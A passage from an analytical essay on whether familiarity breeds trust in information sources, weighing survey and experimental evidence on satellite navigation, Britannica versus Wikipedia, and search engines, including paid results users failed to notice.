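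### Relying on a source without trusting it

People can also come to rely more on a technology while still saying they have little trust in it, and one reason is that they lose the skills it replaces. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios interviewed 60 Australian drivers about driver-assistance systems, and several said that parking aids had weakened their own skills. One man's wife was unhappy with a borrowed car that had no reversing camera because she could no longer park as she used to. Another driver said, "I can't imagine parking without the rear-view camera." These are self-reports, and nobody measured how well the drivers parked, but someone this reliant on the camera would probably keep using it even if they began to doubt it.

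An institution can also remove the alternative, as when an employer replaces a help desk with a chatbot. O'Neill's exception then applies, and using the chatbot is poor evidence of trust because people have no other option. A default has a similar but weaker effect. Someone whose phone comes with a search engine already installed never has to choose it, so they may never ask whether it is any good. They will also see it more often than its rivals, so Mrkva and Van Boven would expect them to like it more.

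Other people's use of a technology can be better evidence of its accuracy than one's own familiarity with it. If a thousand colleagues have used a database for years without complaint, it is probably not terrible. But this depends on some of them having checked it. If each of them relies on it because the others do, a thousand users provide no more evidence than the first one did. A newcomer usually can't tell whether anyone has checked.

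Even people with an alternative may not act on their doubts. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios describe an experiment on automated cars in which drivers reported stronger intentions to intervene when the car drove aggressively, but still rarely intervened. A survey alone would have recorded these drivers as wary without showing how much they relied on the car.

### Panics that fade

Public alarm is also a social cue, and it can fade for reasons unrelated to how well a technology works. In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), the psychologist Amy Orben described a recurring pattern. A new technology spreads, especially among young people, and the public begins to worry about its effects. In the 1940s, people feared that children were becoming addicted to radio crime dramas. Politicians turn to scientists for answers, but the scientists start almost from scratch because they have no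 general theory from earlier technologies to apply. Before they reach firm conclusions, public worry and research money shift to a newer technology, and the cycle repeats.

On this account, alarm about radio could give way to alarm about television without anyone showing that radio was harmless. Someone looking back might conclude that people had got used to radio and learned to trust it, when they had mostly stopped discussing it.

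The cycle doesn't show whether a technology is accurate or inaccurate. The worries Orben describes are mainly about harm to children and society, which is a separate matter from accuracy. Earlier alarms faded, but that doesn't show they were baseless. Public alarm also differs from a user's wariness, since a parent may worry about what television does to children and still believe everything on the evening news.

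### When familiarity makes people warier

None of these processes is inevitable. Sato, Chancey and Yamani (2025), in *Automation to Autonomy*, found that neither trust nor the allocation of visual attention changed over time. Experience can also teach people what a system can't do. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios cite a month-long study in which drivers came to understand a collision-avoidance system better and respond to it better. The two researchers also describe road tests of a prototype automated car. After repeated trips, drivers understood the car more accurately and felt safer in it, but their overall trust did not rise.

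Bad experiences can also produce doubt that later success doesn't remove. A Dalhousie University blog post, *Most people don't trust automation and it gets worse*, describes an experiment in which people's trust in an automated system fell as they used it and didn't recover when the system improved. The researchers attribute this partly to the lack of feedback, since participants couldn't know the system was getting better unless they assessed its performance themselves. In the table above, missing feedback makes a bad source look good, but here it left people suspicious of a system that had improved, presumably because they no longer assumed it was right by default. So a lack of feedback may preserve people's existing opinions rather than always making them more trusting.

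## Satellite navigation and the drivers who follow it

A driver whose satellite navigation, or sat-nav, sends them down a dead end usually finds out within minutes. This makes the noticed share *d* high, so trust should follow reliability more closely here than with most sources of information.

Some navigation errors stay hidden. A driver who arrives on time rarely learns that another route would have been ten minutes faster. In 2026 IAM RoadSmart, a British road-safety charity, warned about drivers who leave congested main roads for rural ones, where more people die each year than on any other type of road. A driver who saves five minutes this way has no reason to think the advice was wrong. Other problems affect people other than the driver. At Easter, navigation systems send holiday traffic off the A13 in Switzerland and into nearby villages, according to *Preventing GPS-caused traffic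 chaos*, an article from the Swiss National Science Foundation.

There seem to be only one-off surveys of public trust in sat-navs, not a long-running one. Varden and Haber questioned more than 200 drivers for *Driver's Attitudes Toward the Safety of In-Vehicle Navigation Systems* (2009), and over 90% considered the devices harmless and were not wary of them. The drivers also trusted directions from a device more than directions from people. In a 2026 survey of 1,601 British drivers by the RAC, a motoring organisation, 89% of sat-nav users said they sometimes ignore the directions and 12% said they follow them without question, according to TaxiPoint's *LOCAL KNOWLEDGE WINS*. These results don't show that drivers grew warier, because the first survey covered views on danger and the second covered behaviour, and someone who thinks their sat-nav is safe may still ignore it because they know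 a quicker way home.

### Simulated trips with wrong information

Experiments provide better evidence, because the researchers control how often the device is wrong. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Development of Human Factors Guidelines for Advanced Traveler Information Systems* (1998) describes one with 48 drivers who knew Seattle. Each made four simulated trips, two in Seattle and two in "New City", an invented place with the same road layout rotated 90 degrees. Each trip had seven stretches of road. Before each one, drivers had to ask the system whether traffic there was light or heavy, then saw the actual traffic on video. They started each trip with a $15 bonus and lost part of it for choosing slow routes or driving into heavy traffic.

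The information was always right on the first two trips. On the last two, it was wrong about two of the seven stretches for one group of drivers (71% accurate) and four of the seven for the other (43% accurate).

In the experiment, drivers still accepted and used the information when it was 71% accurate. At 43%, their trust in the system fell below their confidence in their own judgement. Earlier research on industrial machinery found that operators switched to manual control when this happened. Drivers' trust dropped after a wrong report and recovered after correct ones, but it recovered less when reports were wrong more often. The Federal Highway Administration recommends accuracy above 71%. Drivers may tolerate accuracy somewhat below that, since the experiment tested no levels between 43% and 71%.

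Drivers therefore became warier of a source that got worse, which contradicts the strong form of the popular belief. But four trips is far fewer than the hundreds a regular sat-nav user makes.

Even when the information was perfectly accurate, drivers lost an average of $10.34 per trip in Seattle and $8.67 in New City. They asked for information about as often in both places, but made worse use of it in Seattle. They were more confident in themselves there, rating their self-confidence at 76.6 out of 100 compared with 71.7 in New City, though they trusted the system no less. Trust fell below self-confidence only in Seattle. So knowing an area can make people more critical of a device whether or not the device is accurate, and this kind of familiarity is different from being used to the device.

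When the information became unreliable, drivers requested it about 35 times per trip instead of 27. This is an understandable reaction to uncertainty, but asking the same faulty system again does not independently verify the information.

In another simulator experiment, twenty people drove through a suburb with directions from either an automated display or a person on a mobile phone. The directions were 100%, 80% or 60% accurate on different trips. Beforehand, people expected more of the automated aid, which fits the findings on algorithm appreciation. Once they used it, their trust in it fell sharply as its accuracy declined. Trust in the human helper fell somewhat less steeply, but the difference was not statistically significant.

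The same drivers made more mistakes as the directions got worse. They made the most when they had no directions and had to answer a telemarketing survey while driving. Even directions that were 60% accurate may therefore have been better than none, although the survey probably distracted the drivers too.

Telling people how reliable a device is may have less effect than letting them find out by using it. *Impact of Device Reliability and Route Exposure on Navigational Performance* describes a simulated task in which drivers used a navigation aid they were told was either 75% or 95% reliable. The stated figure made no significant difference to speed, journey time or any other measure of driving, but performance improved when drivers repeated the task. Drivers may have paid little attention to the number, or speed and journey time may be poor measures of trust.

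### Months on real roads

An early route-guidance system called LISB was tested in Berlin around 1990. Bonsall and Joint (1991) report in *Driver Compliance with Route Guidance Advice* that participants generally used it less as time went on. They often ignored its advice on regular journeys because they thought the routes were poor, but used it more and thought better of it in unfamiliar areas. In a simulator, Bonsall and Joint found that drivers' acceptance of advice closely followed its quality. Drivers were also more likely to accept advice when what they saw around them seemed to support it, for example when the suggested road headed towards the destination or other drivers were taking it.

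A much larger field test had similar results. Karlsson, Skoglund and colleagues (*Patterns of use, perceived benefits and reported effects*, 2015) gave navigation devices to 582 drivers in Greece, Italy, Spain, Sweden and Britain, who used them in their own cars for six months. At the end, about 40% of those who answered said they had trusted the information to a large degree, 35% to a moderate degree, and very few completely.

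On average, drivers' attitudes became less positive over the six months, although Swedish drivers' attitudes improved slightly. Drivers saw less benefit in the devices than they had expected, and complained about incorrect maps, roundabout routes and badly timed spoken instructions. Karlsson and colleagues report a slight fall in use, but their overall percentages suggest a rise. The share of drivers who used the device on fewer than a quarter of their journeys fell from just over half during the trial to 45% in the final questionnaire.

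People who had used navigation before the trial did not trust the devices systematically more or less than people who were new to it, which counts against the idea that familiarity alone builds trust. But Karlsson and colleagues didn't measure how accurate the devices were, and they report trust only at the end, so their results show that disappointment grew, not that trust fell. Trust also correlated more strongly with drivers' attitudes (0.62) than with how much they used the device (0.32).

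Even experienced users leave their sat-nav off on most trips. For *The use of navigation systems in naturalistic driving* (2016), Knapper, van Nes and colleagues lent camera-equipped cars to 21 people who normally used navigation at least once a week, and recorded their driving for about a month. The drivers switched navigation on for 300 of 1,306 trips, or 23%. The reported odds imply that they used it on about 38% of the trips they made only once during the study and 12% of the trips they repeated. They used it on about a third of trips longer than five kilometres and 5% of shorter ones.

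This shows that drivers choose when to rely on navigation, but not that they distrust it the rest of the time, since most people already know the way to work. It also means they use it mostly where they know the roads least, and so are least able to tell when an instruction is wrong.

### Serious incidents in the news

Lin, Kuehl and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding “Death by GPS”*, studied incidents in which satellite navigation went badly wrong. They asked several police forces and American safety agencies whether anyone kept a database of such incidents, and found none, so they searched English-language news published since 2010. They collected reports of 158 incidents, in which 52 people died.

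| Type of incident | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Crash involving one vehicle | 51 | A lorry hits a low bridge |
| Crash with another vehicle | 26 | A lorry on a road closed to lorries kills a father and daughter in a car |
| Crash with a pedestrian or cyclist | 13 | A driver kills a cyclist while zooming in on the map |
| Stranded or stuck | 31 | A British family spends four days on a muddy road in the Australian outback |
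| Long detour | 25 | Skiers bound for La Plagne in the Alps arrive in Plagne, 715 km away |
| Driving on the wrong side | 7 | A driver covers 48 km on the wrong side of a highway |
| Trespass | 5 | A driver goes up a private driveway and ends up in a fight with the owners |

Lin and colleagues could identify a technological cause in about 120 incidents. In 64 of these, the device had the road in the right place but had missing or wrong information about it. Most often, its data didn't show that the road was narrow or unpaved (30 incidents) or that a bridge was low (17). Eighteen incidents involved unclear instructions or displays. In one, a driver was told at night to turn right where a railway line ran beside a freeway entrance. He turned onto the tracks, drove ten kilometres and jumped out before a train destroyed the car. Another 18 involved the choice of route. In one of these, the "shortest"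 option led a Canadian couple onto a little-maintained road in Nevada, where the husband died.

These reports cannot show how often navigation causes serious incidents. Calculating a rate requires a count of all such incidents and a count of all trips made with navigation, and Lin and colleagues had neither. Journalists are more likely to cover deaths and bizarre mistakes than minor collisions, but some fatal crashes leave no witness who could say what the sat-nav did. The reports don't show whether the 158 incidents are most of the true total or a small fraction of it. The researchers add that navigation has probably saved many lives too, for example by guiding people to emergency services, and news reports would mostly miss those cases.

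Comparisons within the collection are also hard to interpret. Where the reports showed whether the driver was local, 78% of incidents involved people from outside the area. One of them, who had driven into a swamp, said, "I don't know the area at all, so I just thought it was okay." But people also use navigation more on unfamiliar roads, so much of the 78% may reflect where they use it rather than any greater danger there. In the study by Knapper and colleagues, about 70% of the trips with navigation switched on were trips that drivers made only once, though not all such trips are outside the driver's home area.

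Not all of the incidents involve too much trust. Distraction contributed to 21 of the fatal ones, almost half, and a driver who hits someone while adjusting a map may not have trusted it. The reports also rarely include how long drivers had used their devices, so it's unclear from them whether long experience made people careless.

A crash near Milton Keynes in England in November 2023 shows that directions can mislead even when the route is right. A woman apparently following spoken directions drove the wrong way down a slip road onto the A5, and she and another driver died in a head-on collision. National Highways (2024), which runs England's main roads, later drove the route using Google Maps, Apple Maps and Waze. None of them directed drivers past the no-entry signs, but a spoken instruction came just as the car reached the top of the slip road. An accuracy score based only on the routes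 would have missed this problem, and although feedback came quickly, it came through the collision itself. The BBC's *Sat-nav companies make changes after fatal crash* reports that Google and Apple agreed to change their audio prompts.

### Why good directions can leave drivers unprepared

Drivers who trust a sat-nav because it works on ordinary trips can trust it far too much on unusual ones. Suppose its directions are safe on 99.9% of ordinary trips, but one trip in 500 is unusual, perhaps because of snow or an unpaved road, and on those its directions are safe only half the time. Its directions are then safe on 99.8% of all trips. A driver who expects that rate on every trip will be almost exactly right on average, but on a snowy mountain track they should expect 50%.

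Experience does little to teach drivers that navigation is less reliable on unusual trips. Someone who makes 200 trips a year with navigation will take an unusual one every two and a half years on average, and the directions will fail on such a trip about once every five years. Thousands of correct turns in town are hardly any evidence that the device accounts for winter closures on mountain roads. Fast feedback does little to help drivers learn about errors this rare, especially if the first one is fatal.

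Because a sat-nav is nearly always right, a sensible driver would check its instructions only when something looks odd, for example when the tarmac ends. But complacency makes people less likely to look, and someone who has never learned the area may not recognise that anything is odd. The drivers in the American simulator were more critical in Seattle because they had their own idea of where the traffic would be. Someone who always follows the sat-nav may not develop such an idea, even about their own city.

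That last step depends on whether navigation weakens people's knowledge and skill. *GPS use and navigation ability* (Miola, Muffato and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 23 studies and found that people who use GPS more tend to know their surroundings slightly less well (a correlation of −0.18) and to report a poorer sense of direction (−0.25). It found no clear relationship with wayfinding, the ability to plan and follow a route. The evidence is weak, since 69% of the studies had a moderate or high risk of bias. Two experiments on knowledge of surroundings found that people who used GPS learned more than a comparison group, two found that they learned less, and two found no difference.

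Correlations like these could arise because people who get lost easily buy a sat-nav. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, tried to settle this by testing people twice. They gave 50 regular drivers in Montreal, aged 19 to 35, tests in virtual mazes surrounded by landmarks such as mountains and trees. About three years later, they retested 13 of them. Those who had used GPS for more hours in between declined more on three of 11 measures: finding objects after the researchers rearranged the choice of paths (a correlation of −0.68), drawing a map of a maze (−0.52) and using landmarks (−0.32).

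Thirteen people is a very small sample. The follow-up was unplanned, many of the original participants had moved away or could not be reached, and the hours of GPS use were people's own estimates. Dahmani and Bohbot argue that GPS use caused the decline, because people who used it more did not report a worsening sense of direction, as they might have if they had turned to GPS because their skills were failing. But the confidence interval for that correlation runs from −0.92 to 0.98, which is too wide to rule out a strong correlation in either direction.

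The 13 drivers also reported relying on GPS in more situations than they had three years earlier, but they did not feel significantly more dependent on it. If this is common, drivers may be poor judges of how well they would manage without GPS, and surveys of how dependent they feel would miss part of the change.

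## Printed encyclopedias and Wikipedia

People who look something up in an encyclopedia seldom find out when the entry was wrong, unlike drivers with a sat-nav, so the noticed share *d* is probably very low. The strong form of the popular belief is therefore most likely to hold for encyclopedias.

### Britannica's reputation and its errors

There seems to be no series of surveys on how much people trusted printed encyclopedias, so the evidence is mostly about how publishers earned trust and what critics found when they checked. *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, first published in Edinburgh between 1768 and 1771, relied heavily on famous contributors. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell and the biologist Thomas Huxley wrote for its ninth edition in the late nineteenth century, and Albert Einstein wrote about space-time for the thirteenth in 1926. Many articles ended with the author's initials, which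 readers could look up in a list of names and positions.

Readers trust an encyclopedia because they recognise the university or eminent scholar behind it, and they believe its articles because they trust the encyclopedia. Sahut and Tricot (2017) call this a downward process of authority. It works instantly and requires no experience of the source, but it only lets readers check who wrote an article, not whether the article is right.

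For much of the twentieth century, Encyclopaedia Britannica sold its sets door to door for hundreds of dollars each. In 1976 the US Federal Trade Commission ruled that its salespeople had deceived households about why they were calling. The ruling was a reason to doubt the company's honesty, but not the accuracy of its articles. Few families who had paid so much for one encyclopedia would have bought a second to check it against.

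The American physicist Harvey Einbinder checked the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and listed its errors and outdated articles at length in *The Myth of the Britannica* (1964). One article repeated the legend that Galileo dropped weights from the Leaning Tower of Pisa, and hundreds of long articles came from editions more than fifty years old. Since the 1930s, the publisher had revised only part of the set for each new printing, so an old article could remain for decades in a set with a recent date on the title page.

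Einbinder's list shows that errors could stay in a prestigious encyclopedia for a very long time without most of its readers noticing. Because he was looking for faults, the list can't show what share of Britannica was correct.

Britannica still had an excellent reputation fifty years later. In 2014, two years after the company announced the end of the printed edition, YouGov found that 83% of British people had at least a fair amount of trust in its accuracy, and 38% had a great deal. Most of them can't have tested it much, but Britannica had published a largely new edition in 1974, so their trust may still have been well-founded. Some had perhaps also relied on librarians and teachers who knew the encyclopedia better.

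*How trust in Wikipedia evolves* (Mothe and Sahut, 2018) describes an experiment by Flanagin and Metzger in which teenagers found the same information more credible when it appeared to come from Britannica than from Wikipedia. Adults paid more attention to the content and judged Wikipedia's articles as credible as Britannica's. Reputation therefore seems to matter most to readers who are least able to judge an article for themselves, although this is only one experiment.

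### Whether trust in Wikipedia rose

When Wikipedia began in January 2001, it had no such reputation, no university behind it and no eminent contributors. Sahut and Tricot think a source like this has to build its authority starting with individual readers. Readers who repeatedly find its information credible start to trust it, and once enough people trust it, society recognises it as an authority. This takes much longer than relying on a university's reputation.

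Many prominent people were scornful of Wikipedia at first. In 2006 the comedian Stephen Colbert joked on television that people could change reality by editing it, and academics warned the public against it. Jimmy Wales, one of its two founders, says in Reason's *Can You Trust Wikipedia?* that it went from "kind of a joke" to one of the few things people trust. But nobody seems to have polled the general public about Wikipedia's accuracy in its first few years, and ordinary readers may have been much less wary than its critics.

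The existing surveys measure different things. Pew Research Center's *Wikipedia, past and present* (2011) reports how many Americans used the site. *Wikipedia Readership Survey 2011/Results*, from the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, covers people who already read it. YouGov asked the British public about trust, but only in 2014.

| Survey | People asked | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
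| Pew Research Center, 2007 | American adults | Looking for information on Wikipedia | 25% |
| Pew Research Center, 2010 | American adults | Looking for information on Wikipedia | 42% |
| Wikimedia Foundation, 2011 | Wikipedia readers | Choosing Wikipedia in search results because they trust it | 51% |
| YouGov, 2014 | British adults | Trusting its authors to tell the truth | 64% |
| YouGov, 2014 | British adults | Trusting its information to be accurate | 67% |

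Only the two American figures form a trend, and they measure use. The growth in internet access explains only part of the increase. Between 2007 and 2010, the share of American adults who used the internet rose from 71% to 79%, while the share of those internet users who used Wikipedia rose from 36% to 53%. College graduates were the most likely to use it, at 69% of those online, even though they had probably heard more of the academic criticism than most people.

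This rise in use is weak evidence of growing trust. Wikipedia was free, covered almost everything and often appeared near the top of search results, so people might have used it more without trusting it more. The Wikimedia Foundation's figure has a selection effect, since people who distrusted Wikipedia were less likely to read it.

In YouGov's most famous comparison, 64% of British people trusted Wikipedia's authors to tell the truth, and 61% trusted BBC journalists. The gap is too small to be significant, and YouGov had asked about the journalists the previous October. The question was also about honesty rather than accuracy, and volunteers can easily make honest mistakes.

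Wikipedia trailed Britannica by 16 percentage points in public trust in its accuracy. The gap in strong trust was much wider, because only 7% of people trusted Wikipedia's accuracy a great deal. Most people who trusted its accuracy were therefore still somewhat wary. Only 52% of British people had ever used Wikipedia for research, so at least 12% of the public trusted its authors without having used it that way. Some of them may have read it for fun, but others must have relied on what they had heard.

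No later poll up to 2026 seems to have repeated YouGov's questions. Use of Wikipedia clearly grew, and by 2014 most British people trusted it moderately, but the polling doesn't establish a trend in public trust. The popular story that people overcame their initial distrust is plausible, but there is no measurement of that initial distrust.

### The comparison in Nature

Whether a rise in trust would support the strong form depends on what happened to Wikipedia's reliability. The best-known measurement of its accuracy is a news investigation in the journal *Nature*, Jim Giles's *Internet encyclopaedias go head to head* (2005). *Nature* took articles on the same scientific subjects from the websites of Wikipedia and Britannica and sent each pair to an expert in the subject, who didn't know which article came from which encyclopedia. The experts returned 42 usable reviews.

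The reviewers found four serious errors in each encyclopedia, such as misunderstandings of important concepts. They also counted 162 smaller factual errors, omissions and misleading statements in Wikipedia (about four per article) and 123 in Britannica (about three per article).

In March 2006 Encyclopaedia Britannica published *Fatally Flawed*, a detailed rebuttal of *Nature*'s comparison of its articles with Wikipedia's. It complained that *Nature* had sent reviewers only excerpts of some Britannica articles and then counted the missing material as omissions. Some of the text came from Britannica's yearbook or its encyclopedia for students, and some had been stitched together by *Nature* from separate articles. The company also said that *Nature* had not verified the reviewers' criticisms and that many of them were wrong. It objected to *Nature*'s conclusion that Wikipedia came close to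 Britannica, since by *Nature*'s own count Wikipedia had about a third more errors.

*Nature* refused to retract the article. It replied that it had set out to compare what the two websites offered, and that the reviewers' mistakes should have affected both encyclopedias equally because the reviewers didn't know which one they were reading. It also pointed out that Britannica had disputed fewer than half of the errors attributed to it.

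The reply is persuasive on the objection about careless reviewers but less so on the one about excerpts. If *Nature* cut Britannica's articles more often than Wikipedia's, reviewers would have overcounted Britannica's omissions, and the real gap would be wider than the reported one. Even so, the comparison is strong evidence that Wikipedia's science articles were not far worse than Britannica's in 2005, though it provides little evidence about articles on history or biography.

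The counts also don't give either encyclopedia's reliability *r*, because nobody counted the correct statements. If each article had contained 100 checkable statements, four errors would mean that 96% were right, and three would mean 97%. Nine years later, YouGov's respondents saw a much bigger difference between the two encyclopedias. They may have been thinking of subjects other than science, or of vandalism, but Britannica's older reputation probably also influenced them.

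### How Wikipedia repairs errors

A single comparison can't show whether Wikipedia became more reliable, but the history of its rules gives some reason to think it did. In 2005 the American journalist John Seigenthaler discovered that his Wikipedia biography falsely linked him to the assassinations of John and Robert Kennedy. The claim had been there for about four months. The case embarrassed the editors because they relied mainly on one another to catch errors. They had assumed that if a statement survived, other contributors had accepted it, but perhaps nobody competent had read it.

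Sahut and Tricot trace French Wikipedia's citation rules to criticism of this kind between 2005 and 2007. Under these rules, editors should link statements to published sources so that readers can check them and don't have to trust an anonymous volunteer. In effect, Wikipedia relies on the authority of universities and publishers to make up for its own lack of authority. Readers have reason to be careful with statements that lack a link.

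Other repairs don't require readers to do anything. Wikipedia keeps every earlier version of an article, so an editor who spots vandalism can compare versions and restore the previous one within seconds. Volunteers patrol a running list of recent changes and watch articles they care about. Automated programs help because volunteers couldn't read everything. *Wikipedia at 25* (Seets, Lieb and Smith, 2026) reports that people and programs made an average of 5.7 edits a second in 2024. Approved programs made nearly 40% of those edits, and their tasks include updating statistics, fixing links and removing vandalism.

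Administrators can also lock an article or restrict who may edit it. In 2006, Colbert told his viewers to edit Wikipedia to say that the number of elephants had tripled. According to Wales, administrators locked the page within seconds because Wikipedia's editors watched the programme too.

These defences work best against conspicuous errors. A false claim on national television that the number of elephants has tripled attracts attention at once, while a plausible lie about a retired journalist can last for months. This could make readers' trust rise faster than reliability. Suppose a group of articles contains 50 obvious errors, of which readers notice 40, and 50 subtle ones, of which they notice one. If patrols then remove 45 of the obvious errors, and readers notice four of the remaining five and still notice one subtle error, the total falls by 45%, from 100 to 55, but the number that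 readers notice falls by about 88%, from 41 to five.

*Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia* (Baigutanova et al., 2023) covers a longer period than the *Nature* comparison. It found that the share of sentences that need a citation but lack one fell by 20 percentage points over a decade. More than half of the sentences that need a citation now have one. The share of references to sources that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable stayed below 1%. New editors who had worked on the same article as experienced ones were better at avoiding unreliable sources afterwards.

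A reference doesn't guarantee that a statement is true, because the source may be wrong or may not support the statement. True statements can also lack citations. The measure of unreliable sources depends on the editors' own list of which sources are reliable, so it can't detect mistakes in that list. Better referencing is still moderately good evidence of better articles, partly because it makes errors easier for other editors to find.

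The improvement was also uneven. In March 2016, Sahut and Tricot counted 48,469 articles without references in the French edition, roughly 3% of its articles, and 87,173 "citation needed" tags. Each tag marks a failure to cite a source, but it also shows readers which statement to doubt. Averages over long periods are hard to interpret because the collection of articles that readers are trusting changes so much. The English edition grew from 0.4 million articles in 2005 to 6.9 million in 2025.

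Wikipedia probably became more reliable as it became more popular, so even a clear rise in trust would neither support nor refute the strong form of the popular belief.

### French students and their teachers

Mothe and Sahut's survey suggests experience is only one influence on trust. In 2012 they questioned 841 people in France, aged 11 to 25, at six lower secondary schools, four upper secondary schools and several universities. About 93% said the information they found on Wikipedia was mostly accurate. When respondents described the site in their own words, only one mentioned finding mistakes. Wikipedia certainly contained more mistakes than this response rate would suggest, so the survey is a good example of a low *d*.

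University students used Wikipedia more often than school pupils, but master's students trusted it less for academic work than undergraduates or upper secondary pupils did. Upper secondary pupils, in turn, trusted it less than the youngest pupils. Master's students trusted it much more for leisure, such as looking up video games or television series, than for their studies. The youngest pupils trusted it more for schoolwork than for leisure.

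The students' own experience can't easily explain this pattern, because the groups reported finding Wikipedia similarly accurate. Older students also hadn't lost faith in encyclopedias in general, since they still trusted printed ones for academic work. Mothe and Sahut attribute much of the difference to teachers. About 54% of respondents had heard a teacher criticise Wikipedia. Only 32% of the youngest pupils thought their teachers had a low opinion of it, compared with 67% of upper secondary pupils and 77% of master's students.

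The question about schoolwork may have measured whether students expected to lose marks for citing Wikipedia, as well as whether they thought it was accurate. Outside the youngest group, half of the respondents said they refused to cite Wikipedia, and another 32% said it depended on the teacher. Mothe and Sahut also mention studies in other countries in which students hid their use of Wikipedia for homework. Teachers' warnings may have affected students' willingness to admit using Wikipedia more than their actual use of it.

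A student can also reasonably demand more from an article when writing a dissertation than when looking up a television series, even if their estimate of its accuracy stays the same.

Comparing age groups does not show how individuals changed. The master's students of 2012 had first encountered Wikipedia when it was smaller and public criticism of it was at its height, while the 11-year-olds had grown up with it. Each generation may have kept its first impression. The groups also differed in more than age, because many of the youngest pupils would never go to university and only about 15% of the university students who received the questionnaire answered it. Mothe and Sahut suggested repeating the survey with similar students five or ten years later, which would show whether Wikipedia's reputation in French education had improved.

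Researchers whose work Wikipedia cites can judge some of its articles much better than students can. In *Research citations building trust in Wikipedia*, Areia, Burton and colleagues (2025) asked these researchers what they thought of the citations and of researchers' involvement with the site. The average scores were above seven out of ten. Opinions in the humanities and social sciences differed from those in science, technology and medicine, and book authors' opinions differed from those of article authors.

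This is encouraging, because an author is likely to notice if Wikipedia misrepresents their own paper. However, Areia and colleagues received complete responses to only 750 of the 21,854 surveys they sent (3.4%). Authors who are pleased that Wikipedia cites them may be more inclined to respond, and to give favourable answers. The survey also doesn't show that academics have changed their minds since the 2000s, because nobody asked a similar group the same questions then.

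### Disputes over neutrality

The reputation Wikipedia had gained came under political attack in 2025 and 2026. Co-founder Larry Sanger, who left in 2002, argues that left-wing editors have taken over the site, and the entrepreneur Elon Musk launched an AI-written competitor called Grokipedia. In April 2025 the US Department of Justice threatened the Wikimedia Foundation's tax-exempt status, alleging that the site let foreign actors spread propaganda. A House of Representatives committee also opened an investigation into bias and manipulation, according to News Radio 570 WWNC's *Wikipedia Blocks Co-Founder Larry Sanger After Bias Reform Campaign* (2026).

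One of the main disagreements is about sources. Wikipedia's editors grade news organisations by reliability, and Reason agrees with Sanger that they rate far more right-wing publications than left-wing ones as questionable. Sanger considers this evidence of bias, while Wales says that the right has more low-quality outlets. The numbers alone aren't enough to decide who is right, because an unbiased editor would also produce unequal lists if the outlets differed in quality. Someone would have to check a sample of each outlet's stories against a standard that both sides accept, and such a standard may not exist.

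Wikipedia's co-founders, Wales and Sanger, both publicly criticised its article "Gaza genocide", and Wales said that it failed to meet the site's standards. Editors disciplined three members of a group that had coordinated changes to articles on Israel and Palestine. This case shows that editors sometimes catch manipulation, but not how much they miss.

In June 2026, Wikipedia blocked Sanger from editing after he tried to start a project to change how it represents different viewpoints. Britta Gustafson, an editor since Wikipedia's first year, defends the decision in a July 2026 article on Techdirt's *wikimedia foundation* page. She says the proposed project was allowed, but Sanger broke rules meant to keep discussions fair when he tried to recruit his followers to support it. People who already suspected Wikipedia of suppressing dissent may remember the block better than the explanation.

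These disputes are mostly about bias rather than accuracy. An article can contain only true sentences and still mislead by leaving things out, and a reader who doesn't know the subject can't tell what is missing. But a reader who distrusts the article on Donald Trump can still reasonably trust the one on the boiling point of lead. Seets and colleagues report that the Trump article was the English edition's most viewed in the past decade, with nearly 300 million views. That was only about one in every 3,000 views of the edition, so even a very biased Trump article would hardly change the accuracy of a typical lookup.

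The disputes could have been a good test of whether acquired trust lasts, but no panel study from before and after the attacks seems to exist. If familiarity is enough to sustain trust, regular readers should have gone on trusting Wikipedia. If trust follows politics, it should have fallen mainly among people who sympathise with the critics, even for articles on apolitical subjects such as chemistry.

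Readership figures are not a reliable measure of trust in Wikipedia. Human page views in 2025 were about 8% lower than in the same months of 2024, but the Wikimedia Foundation attributes the fall to generative AI and AI summaries in search results. A person who reads a chatbot's answer instead of a Wikipedia article may trust Wikipedia as much as before. They may also be relying on it without knowing, since developers train chatbots partly on its articles.

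## Search engines and the open web

Search engines seem never to have faced much public distrust. In a telephone survey in early summer 2004, when Google was less than six years old, 68% of Americans who used search engines called them a fair and unbiased source of information, and only 19% disagreed. Fallows (2005) reports in *Search Engine Users* that searching was among the first things people tried online and that most quickly felt comfortable with it. In Pew Research Center's *Search Engine Use 2012*, 66% of users still called search engines fair and unbiased, although the share who searched at least once a day had risen from 35% to 54%.

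A third of users did not call search engines fair, so trust could still have grown, but it did not grow over eight years of heavier use. People may have been warier of the first search engines in the 1990s, but if so, that wariness had mostly faded before Pew asked.

Experienced users were also slightly more sceptical than newcomers. In 2004, 65% of people who had been online for six years or more considered search engines fair, compared with 73% of newer users. Among people who searched daily, 64% considered them fair, compared with 71% of those who searched less often. This doesn't prove that experience made people warier, because those already online in 1998 probably knew more about computers to begin with. But if experience did make people warier, one would expect the 2012 result. By then most users had been online for well over six years, and the overall figure was almost the same as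 the 65% for experienced users in 2004.

Pew's trend concerns fairness, but in 2012 Pew also asked about accuracy, and 73% of users said that most or all of the information they found through search was accurate and trustworthy. Yet about 40% had found contradictory results and been unable to tell which was right, and about a third had discovered that a search had left out something important. Many people trusted search engines despite having noticed these failures. Their trust may have been justified, since 55% thought the quality of the information had improved over time and only 4% thought it had got worse.

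### Paid results that users didn't know about

In 2004, many users lacked a basic fact they needed to judge whether search engines were fair. Only 38% knew that companies had paid for some of the results, and just 18% said they could always tell which ones.

In 2001 a consumer group complained to the US Federal Trade Commission that search engines were mixing advertisements into their results without clear labels, and the commission wrote to the companies asking for clearer ones. But awareness hadn't grown in more than two years, since a survey in January 2002 had already found that 39% of internet users knew about paid results. Fallows also describes a test of 15 search engines by professional librarians. Eight of the search engines labelled paid results with headings that were smaller and duller than the results themselves, and nearly all of the librarians had trouble with at least some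 of the sites.

Ignorance of this kind can sustain trust while it lasts. Suppose someone searches for a hotel, clicks on the top link without realising that the hotel paid for it, and has a pleasant stay. The user remembers a good answer, even though the search engine favoured an advertiser. In the model of hidden errors, the noticed share *d* is close to zero for bias, even if users notice most plainly useless results. They could search every day for ten years without learning anything about how the engine chose its results.

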